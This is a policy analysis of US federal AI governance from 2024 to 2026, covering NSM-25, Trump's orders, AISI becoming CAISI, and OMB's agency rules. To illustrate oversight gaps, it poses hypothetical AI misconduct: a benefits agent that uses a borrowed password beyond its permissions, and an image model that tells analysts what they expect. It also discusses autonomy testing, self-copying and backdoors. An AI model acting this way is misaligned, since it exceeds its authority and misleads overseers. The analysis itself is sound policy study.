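OMB's March 2024 rules for federal agencies did not cover national security systems, a legal category that includes most computer systems for intelligence, military command, weapons and classified information. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, complained at the time that exceptions and waivers for national security significantly undercut the protections. NSM-25 and the White House's companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), were meant to cover AI in national security systems, so that every federal use of AI would fall under either OMB's rules or the framework. OMB's rules would normally cover a Pentagon tool that schedules dental appointments, while the framework would cover one that identifies vehicles in satellite images for intelligence analysts.

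Biden's national security adviser gave broader reasons for the memorandum in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024), his speech launching it. He said private companies were leading the development of AI, whereas the government had been involved early in nuclear physics and the internet. Experts also disagreed about whether progress would level off or accelerate within the decade, and Sullivan wanted a policy that would work in either case. He was most worried that the United States might build the best models and still lose its advantage because rivals deployed theirs faster.

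The memorandum sets three aims for the United States: to lead the world in developing "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", to use powerful AI for national security with appropriate safeguards, and to help build an international framework for governing the technology. The adjectives come from Executive Order 14110, but the memorandum uses them in a goal about staying ahead of other countries.

Sullivan argued that safety would help with that goal, because agencies are slow to adopt systems they do not trust. He compared AI to early railways, where safety standards let trains run faster. A senior official made a similar point in the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power* (2024), saying that agencies experiment less when they are unsure what the law allows. The argument is plausible for a cautious bureaucracy, though neither official offered much evidence.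 It is also a limited defence of safety, since it gives an agency no reason to keep a safeguard that does slow it down.

### Safety includes "unintended behavior"

Unlike Executive Order 14110, the memorandum defines safety and security. AI safety means the mechanisms by which people and organisations reduce the potential for harm from "malicious use, misapplication, failures, accidents, and unintended behavior of AI models". The definition also covers the systems that contain the models and the ways people use them.

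Misalignment fits under "unintended behavior". NIST would treat the benefits agent's use of a borrowed password as a privacy matter, but it is a safety problem under the memorandum, which covers any harm to individuals or society. Potential harm is enough, so officials would not have to wait for someone to misuse the income records.

The definition still doesn't specify whose intentions count. It also describes safety as something organisations do, whereas NIST describes it as a property of a system. An agency could therefore do AI safety work on a model without establishing that the model was safe.

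The memorandum uses "AI security" in its older sense, to mean practices that protect AI systems, including their training data and abilities, from cyber and physical attack, theft and damage. It also orders tests of whether models could help people attack the country, but calls this safety testing.

The memorandum defines a frontier AI model as a general-purpose system "near the cutting-edge of performance", as judged by public benchmarks or similar assessments. The definition has no computing threshold and does not require the model to be dangerous. A model stops qualifying once enough others overtake it, even if it still has all the capabilities that worried its testers. The definition is therefore useful for choosing which new models to test first, but poor for keeping track of old ones. The memorandum uses Executive Order 14110's definitions for other terms, including "dual-use foundation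 model", and does not itself define "trustworthy".

### Who tests for what

The memorandum made the AI Safety Institute (AISI), part of NIST, the government's main point of contact for AI developers. An official on the White House press call called the memorandum the institute's "formal charter". AISI was to lead voluntary, unclassified testing of frontier models before their release, while agencies with secret information were to run classified tests.

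| Risk | Who tests | First tasks | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | AISI; the National Security Agency (NSA) for classified tests | NSA develops rapid classified testing | 21 February 2025 |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Department of Energy | Develop rapid testing, then complete a first evaluation of a frontier model | 21 February and 22 April 2025 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | AISI; the Energy and Homeland Security departments help it plan classified tests | A roadmap for classified tests, then a pilot project at Energy | 22 May and 21 July 2025 |
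| System autonomy | AISI | Include it in preliminary tests of at least two unreleased models | 22 April 2025 |

AISI's preliminary tests were also to cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. By the same April date, AISI had to publish guidance for developers and recommend ways to measure general abilities such as reasoning and writing code. Other agencies had to send AISI their test results within 30 days, and AISI had to report to the president by 21 July and every year after that.

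Classified tests can reveal abilities that public tests miss. In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2024), a line-by-line commentary on the memorandum, Caleb Withers explained that specialised data can greatly improve a model's performance, and that governments hold much of the relevant data on weapons. A public test might therefore underestimate what a hostile state could do with the same model. The Energy Department was to test models as they arrived and, where appropriate, after further training that might bring out hidden abilities. Withers also thought the tests needed care, because another country might mistake them for weapons development.

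AISI could test models only with the companies' consent. According to FedScoop's *AI national security memo aims to avoid U.S. ‘squandering’ its lead*, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let the institute evaluate their models, so the target of testing two models added little. If the tests found that a model could significantly harm public safety, AISI would tell the developer and might recommend precautions, but the memorandum gave it no power to delay a release.

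In CSET's *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, a set of reactions from a Georgetown University research centre, Colin Shea-Blymyer counted eight tasks with deadlines for which AISI was fully or partly responsible. He wrote that the institute lacked significant funding and staff, and that its division of labour with agencies such as the NSA was unclear. The earliest testing deadline fell a month after Biden left office, and Vivek Chilukuri pointed out in the CNAS commentary that meeting any of the later deadlines would depend on the next administration.

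### System autonomy and loss of control

The memorandum does not define "system autonomy". Its instructions for the preliminary tests give two examples: whether a model can "autonomously carry out malicious behavior", and whether it can automate the development and deployment of other models with dangerous capabilities.

Autonomy here means how much a system can do without a person's help. People may still be able to stop an autonomous system, but the most serious loss-of-control scenarios require a good deal of autonomy. A model that needs a person at every step can't do much before somebody notices, whereas one that builds and launches other models could create more activity than its supervisors can check. A test of autonomy therefore gives some idea of how much damage a model could do if people lost control of it, but doesn't measure how likely the model is to resist them.

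The word "malicious" makes the test harder to interpret. If a criminal gives a model a list of hospitals and leaves it to break into their networks, the malice is the criminal's. A model might also attack a network without being asked. The wording could cover both cases, but an evaluator could comply by testing only the first. The benefits agent would probably pass either way, because it took the password to do the job the office had given it.

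The memorandum gave autonomy the least attention of the four risks in the table. It ordered no classified tests for autonomy and did not include it among the topics for AISI's guidance to developers, most of which concern misuse. The list is open, so AISI could have added it. Leaving out classified tests is defensible, because evaluators need secret information to judge whether a model's advice on a nuclear device is correct, but not to see whether a model can copy itself to another computer. The omission from the guidance is harder to defend, since developers are best placed to test for autonomy early.

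### Research topics and every use of "align"

The memorandum directed eight agencies, including the Department of Defense and the National Science Foundation, to prioritise research on AI safety and trustworthiness. It suggested work on interpretability, formal methods, privacy technology, risks to civil liberties and human rights, how people interact with AI, and the social effects of labelling real and AI-generated content. A separate instruction covered research on security, robustness and reliability.

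Neither list includes alignment, though some of the suggested research could help with it. Interpretability might show what a model is pursuing when its behaviour alone doesn't reveal it. Formal methods, which prove mathematically that software meets a specification, would help less, because somebody first has to write the specification. The benefits office never wrote a rule about borrowed passwords, so a proof that the agent followed every written rule would have missed the problem.

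Forms of the word "align" appear four times in the memorandum and once in the overview of the framework.

| Where | What has to align | With what |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum, section 4.1(k) | Agencies' AI policies and procedures | One another |
| Memorandum, section 4.2(a) | The government's AI innovation | Democratic values |
| Memorandum, section 4.2(g) | Departments' guidance | The memorandum's policies, the framework and other policies |
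| Memorandum, section 5(b) | International agreements and initiatives | US policy |
| Framework, overview | AI innovation for national security | Democratic values, including rights, privacy and safety |

Sections 4.1(k), 4.2(g) and 5(b) use the word in the ordinary administrative sense. The two passages about democratic values are a little closer to the researchers' sense, but they concern the government's conduct rather than a model's goals. An agency could violate those values with a perfectly obedient model, for instance by having it track people who attend lawful protests.

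### What the companion framework prohibits

The framework prohibits that use directly. Agencies may not use AI with the intent or purpose to:

- profile, target or track people solely because they exercise their legal rights
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of characteristics such as race, sex, disability or religion
- detect a person's emotional state from data about them, unless there is a lawful and justified reason
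- infer traits such as religion, race or political identity from biometric data alone
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained human oversight
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status
- circulate intelligence reports based solely on AI output without warning readers
- remove a human "in the loop" from critical steps in presidential decisions on nuclear weapons

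Many of these are less strict than the word "prohibited" suggests. Anything an agency does "unlawfully" was already illegal. Agencies may use AI to produce casualty estimates if they test and supervise the system, although FedScoop gave these estimates as an example of a prohibited use. The words "intent or purpose" narrow the list further, since a tool that accidentally disadvantages one ethnic group would not break the prohibition. Breaking Defense (2024) rightly concluded that the two documents were about regulating sensitive uses, not banning them.

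The framework also sets out a "high-impact" category, below the prohibited uses, for AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, rights, safety or several other interests. The framework presumes that certain uses qualify, such as identifying people in real time from biometrics alone for military or police action, or classifying someone as a suspected terrorist. A third category, for AI that affects federal employees, adds duties such as telling staff when AI informed a decision against them.

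Before using high-impact AI, an agency has to weigh its benefits against its risks, test it in a realistic setting and train its operators. It must also check for harmful bias, assign human responsibility for decisions and keep monitoring the system. The agency should show that AI suits the task better than the alternatives. In a letter published by the Brennan Center (2024) that July, civil society groups had complained that many national security programmes had never had a meaningful test of whether they worked. These rules partly answered that complaint.

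An agency's Chief AI Officer can waive any of these practices for up to a year at a time. One permitted reason is that a practice would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Liang (2024) noted in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* that the prohibitions allow no waivers.

### Nuclear decisions and the meaning of "control"

The nuclear rule applies to the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. It covers actions critical to "informing and executing" those decisions, so it extends to the warnings and analysis that reach the president as well as to the launch itself. PBS's *New AI rules for national security agencies balance tech's promise with protection* described it as a ban on systems that would automate the deployment of nuclear weapons, which leaves out the actions that inform the president's decision.

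The rule allows AI in nuclear command as long as people remain at the critical points. Software may sift radar data, for example. The framework doesn't define those points or what the person there must be able to do. An officer who has a few minutes and sees only an AI system's summary is in the loop but may have little basis for disagreeing with it. For high-impact uses, the framework requires steps against this "automation bias", people's tendency to trust a machine too readily. Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, endorsed human involvement in nuclear decisions when they met in Peru on 16 November 2024, according to Liang.

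Both the memorandum and the framework call for military AI to operate within a "responsible human chain of command and control". This military phrase concerns who may give orders and who answers for the results. "Control" here means people's authority over decisions and does not refer to a model's tendencies.

Suppose an image-analysis model has learned to report whatever its analysts seem to expect, and an officer with full authority relies on its report to approve a strike that hits the wrong building. The model was misaligned even though the chain of command was intact. A different model that correctly predicted what a commander would want, and did it before the commander had decided, would still have broken the chain of command.

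The framework requires tests of whether high-impact AI will "perform as intended", and these might catch the first model. One entry on the high-impact list also covers malicious software that spreads by itself or that lets AI rewrite code without human oversight in ways that risk "unintended performance". The entry applies to such software when US agencies themselves operate or deploy it, which they may do if they follow the minimum practices.

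### Praise and objections

A technology industry association and Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, were among the first to praise the memorandum. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024) welcomed the larger role for AISI, but called for compulsory safety requirements and warned against a purely competitive approach. On the press call, a reporter had asked whether the White House would make companies' voluntary promises binding. An official replied that the memorandum mainly concerned the government's own commitments.

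Civil liberties groups doubted that the government would keep those commitments. Patrick Toomey of the ACLU told FedScoop that security agencies "must not be left to police themselves", and the Center for Democracy and Technology made a similar criticism (Miller, 2024, *Biden administration's government guardrails for AI face criticism from advocacy groups*).

The text of the framework supports them. It makes the Chief AI Officer responsible for both removing barriers to AI and managing its risks. The same officer can grant waivers and carry out the "independent" evaluation of any system he or she did not help develop. Agencies must publish the number of waivers but not their inventories of high-impact uses. Some secrecy is unavoidable in intelligence work, but it would not have prevented review by outsiders with security clearances.

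R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, raised the opposite concern in *The U.S. National Security Memorandum on AI*. It warned that China would not respect American limits and that the United States should avoid restricting its own efforts too much. It also questioned giving so much of the work to AISI, a body in the Commerce Department. The point about AISI has some force, given how little money and staff it had. The fear of excessive limits is harder to support, because most of the prohibitions either restate existing law or allow the use under certain conditions.

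### Replacement in June 2026

NSM-25 formally stayed in force for more than 16 months after Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the memorandum. Its definitions section still referred readers to the revoked order. Section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, replaced "National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". The clause does not name the companion framework but almost certainly covers it, since the framework existed to implement NSM-25.

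In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* (Nguyen and Horowitz), former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz saw more continuity than change in the new directive, NSPM-11, partly because it holds people in the chain of command responsible for AI, as the 2024 memorandum did. NSPM-11 bars censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, but its public text has no rule on nuclear decisions and no high-impact category, both of which were in the earlier memorandum. It gave officials 90 days to write a new governance policy and a classified annex, either of which could restore these limits.

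## January to June 2025: the order is revoked and the AI Safety Institute is renamed

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, in a document that otherwise has almost nothing to do with AI. He set out his own AI policy three days later in a separate order, and many accounts have treated the two documents as one.

### Two orders in one week

The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), signed on 20 January, revokes 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including Executive Order 14110 on AI. Its opening section criticises diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy but doesn't mention AI, so it doesn't show whether Trump objected to the reporting duty for large models, the civil rights provisions or the order as a whole.

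The order also started two reviews. Trump's domestic and economic policy chiefs were to examine everything agencies had done under the 78 revoked documents. His national security adviser had 45 days to recommend which of Biden's national security memoranda to rescind. The second review covered NSM-25, which was not rescinded.

Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), followed on 23 January. It required three senior advisers to review all actions agencies had taken under the revoked Executive Order 14110. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy, as far as the law allowed, and to grant exemptions until they had done so. OMB had 60 days to revise its two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. The advisers had 180 days to produce an action plan, which the White House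 published in July.

Order 14148 revoked Order 14110, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports. The wording of Order 14179 probably caused much of the later confusion about which order did so. Its statement of purpose says that it "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives", but none of its other sections revokes anything. In a March 2025 letter to the Speaker of the House, printed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), Trump wrote that Order 14148 had revoked Order 14110. But in December, in an order on state AI laws published in the Federal Register (2025), he wrote that he had revoked it "pursuant to Executive Order 14179".

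The mistake matters because it gives a reason for the revocation that is not in the revoking document. Biden's order was revoked before the review of his AI policy, but an account that begins with Order 14179 suggests that officials reviewed the policy first, found it a barrier and then removed it. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) calls Order 14179 Trump's first initiative on AI and says it told officials to end all of Biden's measures to regulate advanced models. This overstates the order, which required officials to look for conflicts with the new policy and act on them "as appropriate". Work that they did not find in conflict could continue, and AISI, which NIST had set up at Biden's direction, was still running.

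### "Dominance" and "ideological bias"

Section 2 of Order 14179 makes it US policy to maintain and extend the country's "global AI dominance". The purposes it gives are national security, economic competitiveness and "human flourishing".

Biden's order had opened by saying that AI held both "promise and peril". It argued that the country could enjoy the benefits only by reducing the risks, which included fraud, discrimination, disinformation, harm to workers and threats to national security. Both presidents wanted the United States to lead in AI, but Trump's order names no risk from the technology. The only obstacle it describes is government policy, and the words "safe" and "trustworthy" appear only in the title of Biden's order. This omission is weak evidence that officials saw no dangers, because the order is short and left nearly all the substance to the action plan.

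The order's one requirement for AI systems themselves is that they be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", a phrase it doesn't define. Like alignment, this requirement concerns how a model behaves and whose values it reflects. But a model could do exactly what its developer intended and still fail the requirement, if the developer had intended a social agenda. The benefits agent that borrowed a password would meet it, because borrowing a password is neither ideological bias nor a social agenda.

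Biden's order had also warned of bias, chiefly meaning unfair treatment of groups of people. The two meanings can conflict. For example, a company might find that its hiring software ranks women below equally qualified men, and adjust the software until the gap closes. The company has then removed a bias in the sense of Biden's order, but an official applying Trump's order might say that it has engineered a social agenda. This conflict arose in Trump's December order, in which he objected to a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", arguing that it might force models to produce false results.

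### The Paris speech

Vice President JD Vance presented the new policy at an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. According to the transcript in The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*, he said he had not come to talk about "AI safety", the title of the 2023 summit in Britain, but about "AI opportunity". He added that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". In the next sentence, quoted by The Washington Times (2025), he said it would be won by building, from power plants to chip factories.

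Vance also said that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window". *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), an admiring column, included this qualification, but few people remember it. His main target was regulation. He promised to keep American AI "the gold standard worldwide" and warned that too many rules could kill the industry just as it was taking off (Boston Global Forum, *Four Pillars Roundup*, 2025). More than 60 countries signed a joint statement at the summit, but the United States did not (Associated Press, 2025).

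In these passages, Vance used "safety" to mean an attitude he rejected, something like excessive caution. A government can build power plants and also test whether a model helps people make nerve agents. Vance did not tell NIST to stop any tests in the speech, though its staff almost certainly noticed the change in tone.

Britain also declined to sign the statement. Within days it renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would no longer work on bias or the spread of disinformation, according to Fortune (2025). Britain's Labour government had no quarrel with Biden, so Trump's dislike of his predecessor's policies can't fully explain the move away from the word "safety", even if it explains much of what happened in Washington.

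### New terms for outside researchers

AISI worked with a consortium of more than 280 companies, universities and other organisations, each of which signed a research agreement with NIST. In early March 2025 NIST sent the members a revised agreement, which Wired was the first to report. *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It’s Science* (Smith, 2025) reports that NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". Most of that wording comes from Order 14179. The earlier agreement had encouraged members to look for bias and discrimination in model outputs.

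A report in Biometric Update, a trade publication, named the same three terms but described a stricter change, an instruction to scientists to remove all references to them from their objectives. Researchers could still study fairness if NIST had only dropped it from the skills it wants, but probably couldn't if their objectives were not allowed to mention it. Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that by April the directive on ideological bias had begun to reach NIST's own scientists as well.

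Smith, who directs a programme on responsible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that the change confused measurement with politics. She and her colleagues had tested ChatGPT on ten varieties of English. Its responses to the other varieties were worse than its responses to standard American and British English, by 9 per cent for comprehension, 25 per cent for demeaning content and 15 per cent for condescension. She gave the example of a customer service chatbot for public benefits, which would serve some claimants less well because of how they write.

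Smith has the stronger argument, at least on comprehension. An agency of any political outlook would want to know whether a chatbot understands a claimant, because that is part of how well it performs. The administration could fairly reply that developers sometimes tune a model's answers on contested subjects and call the result fairness. NIST could have addressed that concern by asking members to measure political slant as well as unequal performance.

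### From AISI to CAISI

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and stay within NIST. Many people had expected worse for the institute. In February, Fortune had discussed the possibility that the administration would gut it, while noting that Lutnick had praised NIST's scientists and their work on AI at his confirmation hearing.

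He gave his reasons in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). He said that "censorship and regulations" had long been used "under the guise of national security", and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The complaint doesn't fit AISI well, since the institute's tests were voluntary. Lutnick may have had the rest of Biden's policy in mind.

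Lutnick also promised that commercial systems would "remain secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025), writing at the Harvard Kennedy School the next day, found it somewhat contradictory that the same statement both freed innovators from such standards and imposed them. The statement is consistent if Lutnick meant to end pressure over the content of models' output but keep the tests for weapons and hacking. The list of tasks he published with it supports that interpretation.

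AISI had started from a different position. NIST announced in May 2024 that the institute's strategy rested on two principles: beneficial AI depends on safety, and safety depends on science. It was to address risks to national security, public safety and individual rights, according to ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024). The table compares CAISI's list with that strategy and the tasks NSM-25 gave AISI.

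| Area | AISI in 2024 | CAISI from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with developers | The government's main point of contact | The same |
| Voluntary, unclassified tests | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, system autonomy | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons; no mention of autonomy |
| Kinds of risk | National security, public safety, individual rights | National security |
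| Guidance | Safety guidance for developers | Guidelines on the security of AI systems, and help with voluntary industry standards |
| Rivals' models | No such task in NSM-25 | Assess their abilities, their adoption, and any hidden flaws or foreign influence |
| Work abroad | Bring together other countries' safety institutes | Resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology and seek "dominance" of AI standards |

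The word "safety" appears in the statement only as part of the institute's old name. The institute kept all the tests for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, which made up most of the work assigned to AISI under NSM-25.

Autonomy fared worse, because it was not among the examples given when CAISI was told to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list is open, so tests of whether a model can act or copy itself without human help might qualify, but only if someone could already show that the danger was real, and testing is one of the main ways to show that. The duty to test for autonomy under NSM-25 formally continued, since a Commerce Department statement can't repeal a president's memorandum.

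CAISI was also to look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' AI systems. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that changes what a model does, for example by making it write insecure code whenever a prompt mentions a certain company. Evaluators searching for backdoors, like researchers who worry that a model might deceive its overseers, have to look for behaviour that doesn't appear in ordinary tests. CAISI's list mentions searching for backdoors only in foreign systems. An American model that hid its behaviour without being designed to would fall outside the listed tasks, unless the concealment helped with something like a cyberattack.

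### How much did the new name change?

In a second article, in July, Carvao (2025) argued that language about governing AI "is never neutral" and took the renaming as evidence of a deeper turn away from reducing long-term risks and towards speed and global competitiveness. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, saw continuity instead. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties. The group had a reason to stress continuity, since it wanted the institute to survive.

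CAISI's later record gives each of them something. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five areas of focus for the centre:

- the spread of AI through the American economy
- international conditions that favour American AI
- competition with China
- secure deployment of American AI
- protection of American AI from adversaries

The list strongly supports Carvao's argument. It does not mention testing American models for dangerous abilities, though "secure deployment" might include it.

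The centre nevertheless kept testing models. According to NIST, it evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and agreed to support evaluations for federal purchasing. It also signed new testing agreements with AI companies that year. MacKenzie was right about the tests for hacking and weapons, and Carvao about most of the rest, including individual rights, the guidance to developers and the work abroad.

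The institute's testing changed less than its new name suggested, but the consortium's terms of work changed long before its name did. It remained the AI Safety Institute Consortium for more than a year after its revised agreement had reportedly dropped "AI safety". NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium in May 2026, with a new emphasis on measurement, innovation and adoption. Of its six task groups, one restarts earlier work on chemical and biological security, and another still has "Bias Effects" in its title, though its purpose is to make language models reliable enough for intelligence analysts. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* predicted that activity would "resume in earnest" in August 2026, which suggests that the group had not been doing much under either version of the agreement.

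Some accounts also exaggerate how much alignment work there was to lose. The Congressional Research Service describes an apparent shift from AI safety under Order 14110, such as "encoding alignment with human values", to AI security. The emphasis on security fits CAISI, but Biden's order never assigned the task of encoding alignment. AISI's closest work was testing system autonomy, the part of its technical programme that disappeared from the public list.

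## March 2024 to April 2025: OMB's rules for AI used by federal agencies

On 3 April 2025, ten days after the deadline in Trump's Executive Order 14179, OMB replaced Biden's two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. The new memoranda bind nearly every federal agency and can require an office to switch off an AI system. They also kept more of Biden's policy than one would expect from the January orders.

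On 28 March 2024, Biden's budget director issued M-24-10, the first of Biden's memoranda, titled *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024). It required each agency to appoint a Chief AI Officer, list its uses of AI every year, and apply minimum practices to uses that could affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had to stop using any such system that did not follow the practices by 1 December 2024, unless they had an extension or a waiver. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, replaced M-24-10 and kept the same basic design.

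### From two categories to one

The practices in both memoranda apply only to certain uses of AI. The 2024 memorandum divided these uses into two categories, which OMB merged in 2025.

| Category | What the AI's output does | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Rights-impacting (2024) | Serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action about a specific person or organisation, with a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect | Civil rights, civil liberties or privacy; equal opportunities, such as fair access to housing, credit and jobs; access to critical government services |
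| Safety-impacting (2024) | Produces an action, or serves as a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect safety | Human life or well-being; climate or environment; critical infrastructure, including voting; strategic assets, including sensitive government information |
| High-impact (2025) | Serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" | Civil rights, civil liberties or privacy; access to education, housing, insurance, credit, jobs and other programmes; access to critical government services; health and safety; critical infrastructure or public safety; strategic assets |

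The merger removed some duplication. M-24-10 had one list of uses that OMB presumed to affect safety and another for rights, and the same long entry on medical uses appeared in both. OMB replaced the two lists, which had 28 entries in total, with a single list of 15. The new list leaves out systems that detect emotions, control industrial emissions or match children with adoptive parents. An agency could still decide that one of these meets the definition of high-impact AI, though the definition no longer mentions the environment or elections.

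### The required practices side by side

| Practice | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Test in conditions as close as possible to real use; agencies should not use AI that fails to show its benefits | Develop tests and risk plans that reflect expected real-world outcomes |
| Impact assessment | Cover purpose, benefits, risks, possible failures and data; agencies should not use AI unless benefits meaningfully outweigh risks | Cover purpose, benefits, data, effects on privacy and rights, and costs; an official signs to accept the risk |
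| Independent review | By people not directly involved in developing the system | Much the same, as part of the impact assessment |
| Monitoring | Continuous, with human review and fresh tests at least once a year | Testing and periodic human review, "where feasible" |
| Human oversight | Identify decisions the AI may not take without a person; provide a fail-safe where nobody can step in at once | Oversight "suitable" for the use; a fail-safe "when practicable" |
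| Discrimination | For rights-impacting AI, test for significant disparities between groups and reduce harmful ones | Describe measures planned against harms such as unlawful discrimination |
| Notice and appeal | For rights-impacting AI, tell people about adverse decisions; offer human review and a way to opt out, where practicable | Human review and appeal "when appropriate", for all high-impact AI; no duty to notify and no general right to opt out |
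| Waivers | The Chief AI Officer may waive a practice that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | The same grounds, plus an exemption for pilot projects |

Under both memoranda, agencies have to report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary of it where the law allows.

People disagreed about how much had changed. Brookings titled its article *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, while the White House claimed in a fact sheet, reproduced in the Benton Institute's *Fact Sheet*, that the new policies "fundamentally shift perspectives and direction". Greg Barbaccia of the federal chief information officer's office, quoted in a White House (2025) announcement, blamed agencies' slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

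Brookings is closer to the truth about the practices, most of which survived in some form. The new signature requirement may improve accountability, since it identifies who accepted the risk. However, M-25-21 also directs agencies to let officials accept risks at the "lowest appropriate level", and a junior manager may find it hard to refuse a project that the agency's leadership wants.

Most of the protections lost were for individuals, and the exemption for pilot programs could matter more than any of the changes in wording. The deadline for the old practices had already passed, but agencies now had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed the new ones.

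### A model that ranks benefit claims

Suppose the benefits office receives 10,000 claims a month and has enough staff to check 500 of them by hand. It buys a model that scores each claim for the likelihood of fraud or error, and staff check the 500 highest-scoring claims. A person makes every final decision, but a check delays payment by several weeks.

Under M-24-10, the office would have to presume that this model is rights-impacting. The presumption covered any AI used to "control or significantly influence the outcomes" of decisions about eligibility for critical benefits, or of efforts to detect fraud. Only the Chief AI Officer could set the presumption aside, and only after a documented risk assessment. The officer then had to tell OMB within 30 days.

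M-25-21 also lists benefits and fraud detection, but applies the presumption only if the AI "serves as a principal basis for an agency decision or action". Checking someone is itself an action and delays their money, so the office would have a weak argument if it claimed that the score only determines whom to check. But a less senior official may now make the determination by writing to the Chief AI Officer. OMB sees the determination only on request, though the agency still has to publish a summary.

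Now suppose the office tests the model on a typical month of past claims and gets these results:

| Claimants | Claims | Sent for checking | Checks that found a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 8,000 | 300 (3.75%) | 150 (50%) |
| 60 and over | 2,000 | 200 (10%) | 60 (30%) |

Older claimants are more than two and a half times as likely to wait, and the checks on them are less often justified. M-24-10 required agencies to reduce disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, or that would "decrease equity", so the office would probably have had to correct the scores. M-25-21 requires the office to assess the effects on civil rights and describe what it plans to do about harms such as unlawful discrimination. If its lawyers concluded that the gap was lawful, it could record the gap and keep using the scores unchanged.

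The two memoranda also differ on what the office must do for a claimant it turns down because of the model. M-24-10 required it to notify her and give her a way to contact the agency. It might also have had to let her opt out. Agencies could refuse an opt-out if a system looked only for fraud, but this one also looks for honest mistakes. M-25-21 requires a chance to appeal where appropriate, but it doesn't require anyone to tell her that the office used a model, so she may not know what to contest.

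The office could avoid most of these duties for a while by running the model as a pilot in one region. M-25-21 exempts pilots of limited scale and duration if the Chief AI Officer certifies them. The office would still have to let claimants opt in or out "when possible" and follow the practices where practicable. M-24-10 also encouraged pilots, but its exclusions covered only AI that an agency was evaluating for purchase or testing in controlled conditions, so a pilot with real claimants would normally have had to follow the practices.

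### Judging the use and not the model

The office can follow either set of rules without asking what the model is disposed to do. Both memoranda define "risks from the use of AI" by what might be wrong with a decision or action, for example that it is ineffective, unsafe or unlawful. They list seven factors that can cause such risks:

- inaccurate or misleading outputs
- unreliable, ineffective or non-robust outputs
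- discriminatory outputs
- outputs that contribute to harmful actions
- tools that don't suit the task
- use of AI where people expect a human to be responsible
- attackers who manipulate the system

An agency following this list would notice a model that had learned the wrong goal only if that goal led to a bad output.

This approach suits the ranking model well. The model can only produce a number, so a test on past claims would show the office nearly everything it needs to know about how the model behaves. Agencies often can't inspect a vendor's code, and both memoranda let them test a product by sending it queries and checking the answers. The consequences also depend heavily on how a system is used. Face-matching software is harmless when an archivist sorts old photographs with it, but it may put an innocent person in jail when a detective uses it to identify a suspect.

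Classifying AI by its use also avoids a weakness of the computing threshold in Executive Order 14110, which ignores how a model is used. Both OMB memoranda specify that no system is too simple to count as AI, so a small statistical model with 20 variables is high-impact if an agency refuses pensions largely because of its scores. A frontier model isn't high-impact if staff only use it to polish their emails.

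The agent that borrowed a password is a harder case. The practices would apply because the office uses it to decide claims, but they would focus on those decisions, and all 400 were correct. M-24-10 required agencies to identify the decisions that AI may not make without a person. An official listing them would think of refusals and penalties, but probably not of logging in with a borrowed password.

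The office would still have some protection. Both memoranda recognise that AI can create risks through background tasks that nobody notices, and M-25-21 requires monitoring designed to detect "unforeseen circumstances". Ordinary cybersecurity rules, which neither memorandum replaces, would treat the login as unauthorised. But most of these measures would reveal the problem only after the agent had used the password. To find it earlier, the office would have to red-team the agent with a planted password. M-24-10's requirement to assess "possible failure modes" of the AI and the broader system came closest to mandating such a test, but OMB left that phrase out of M-25-21.

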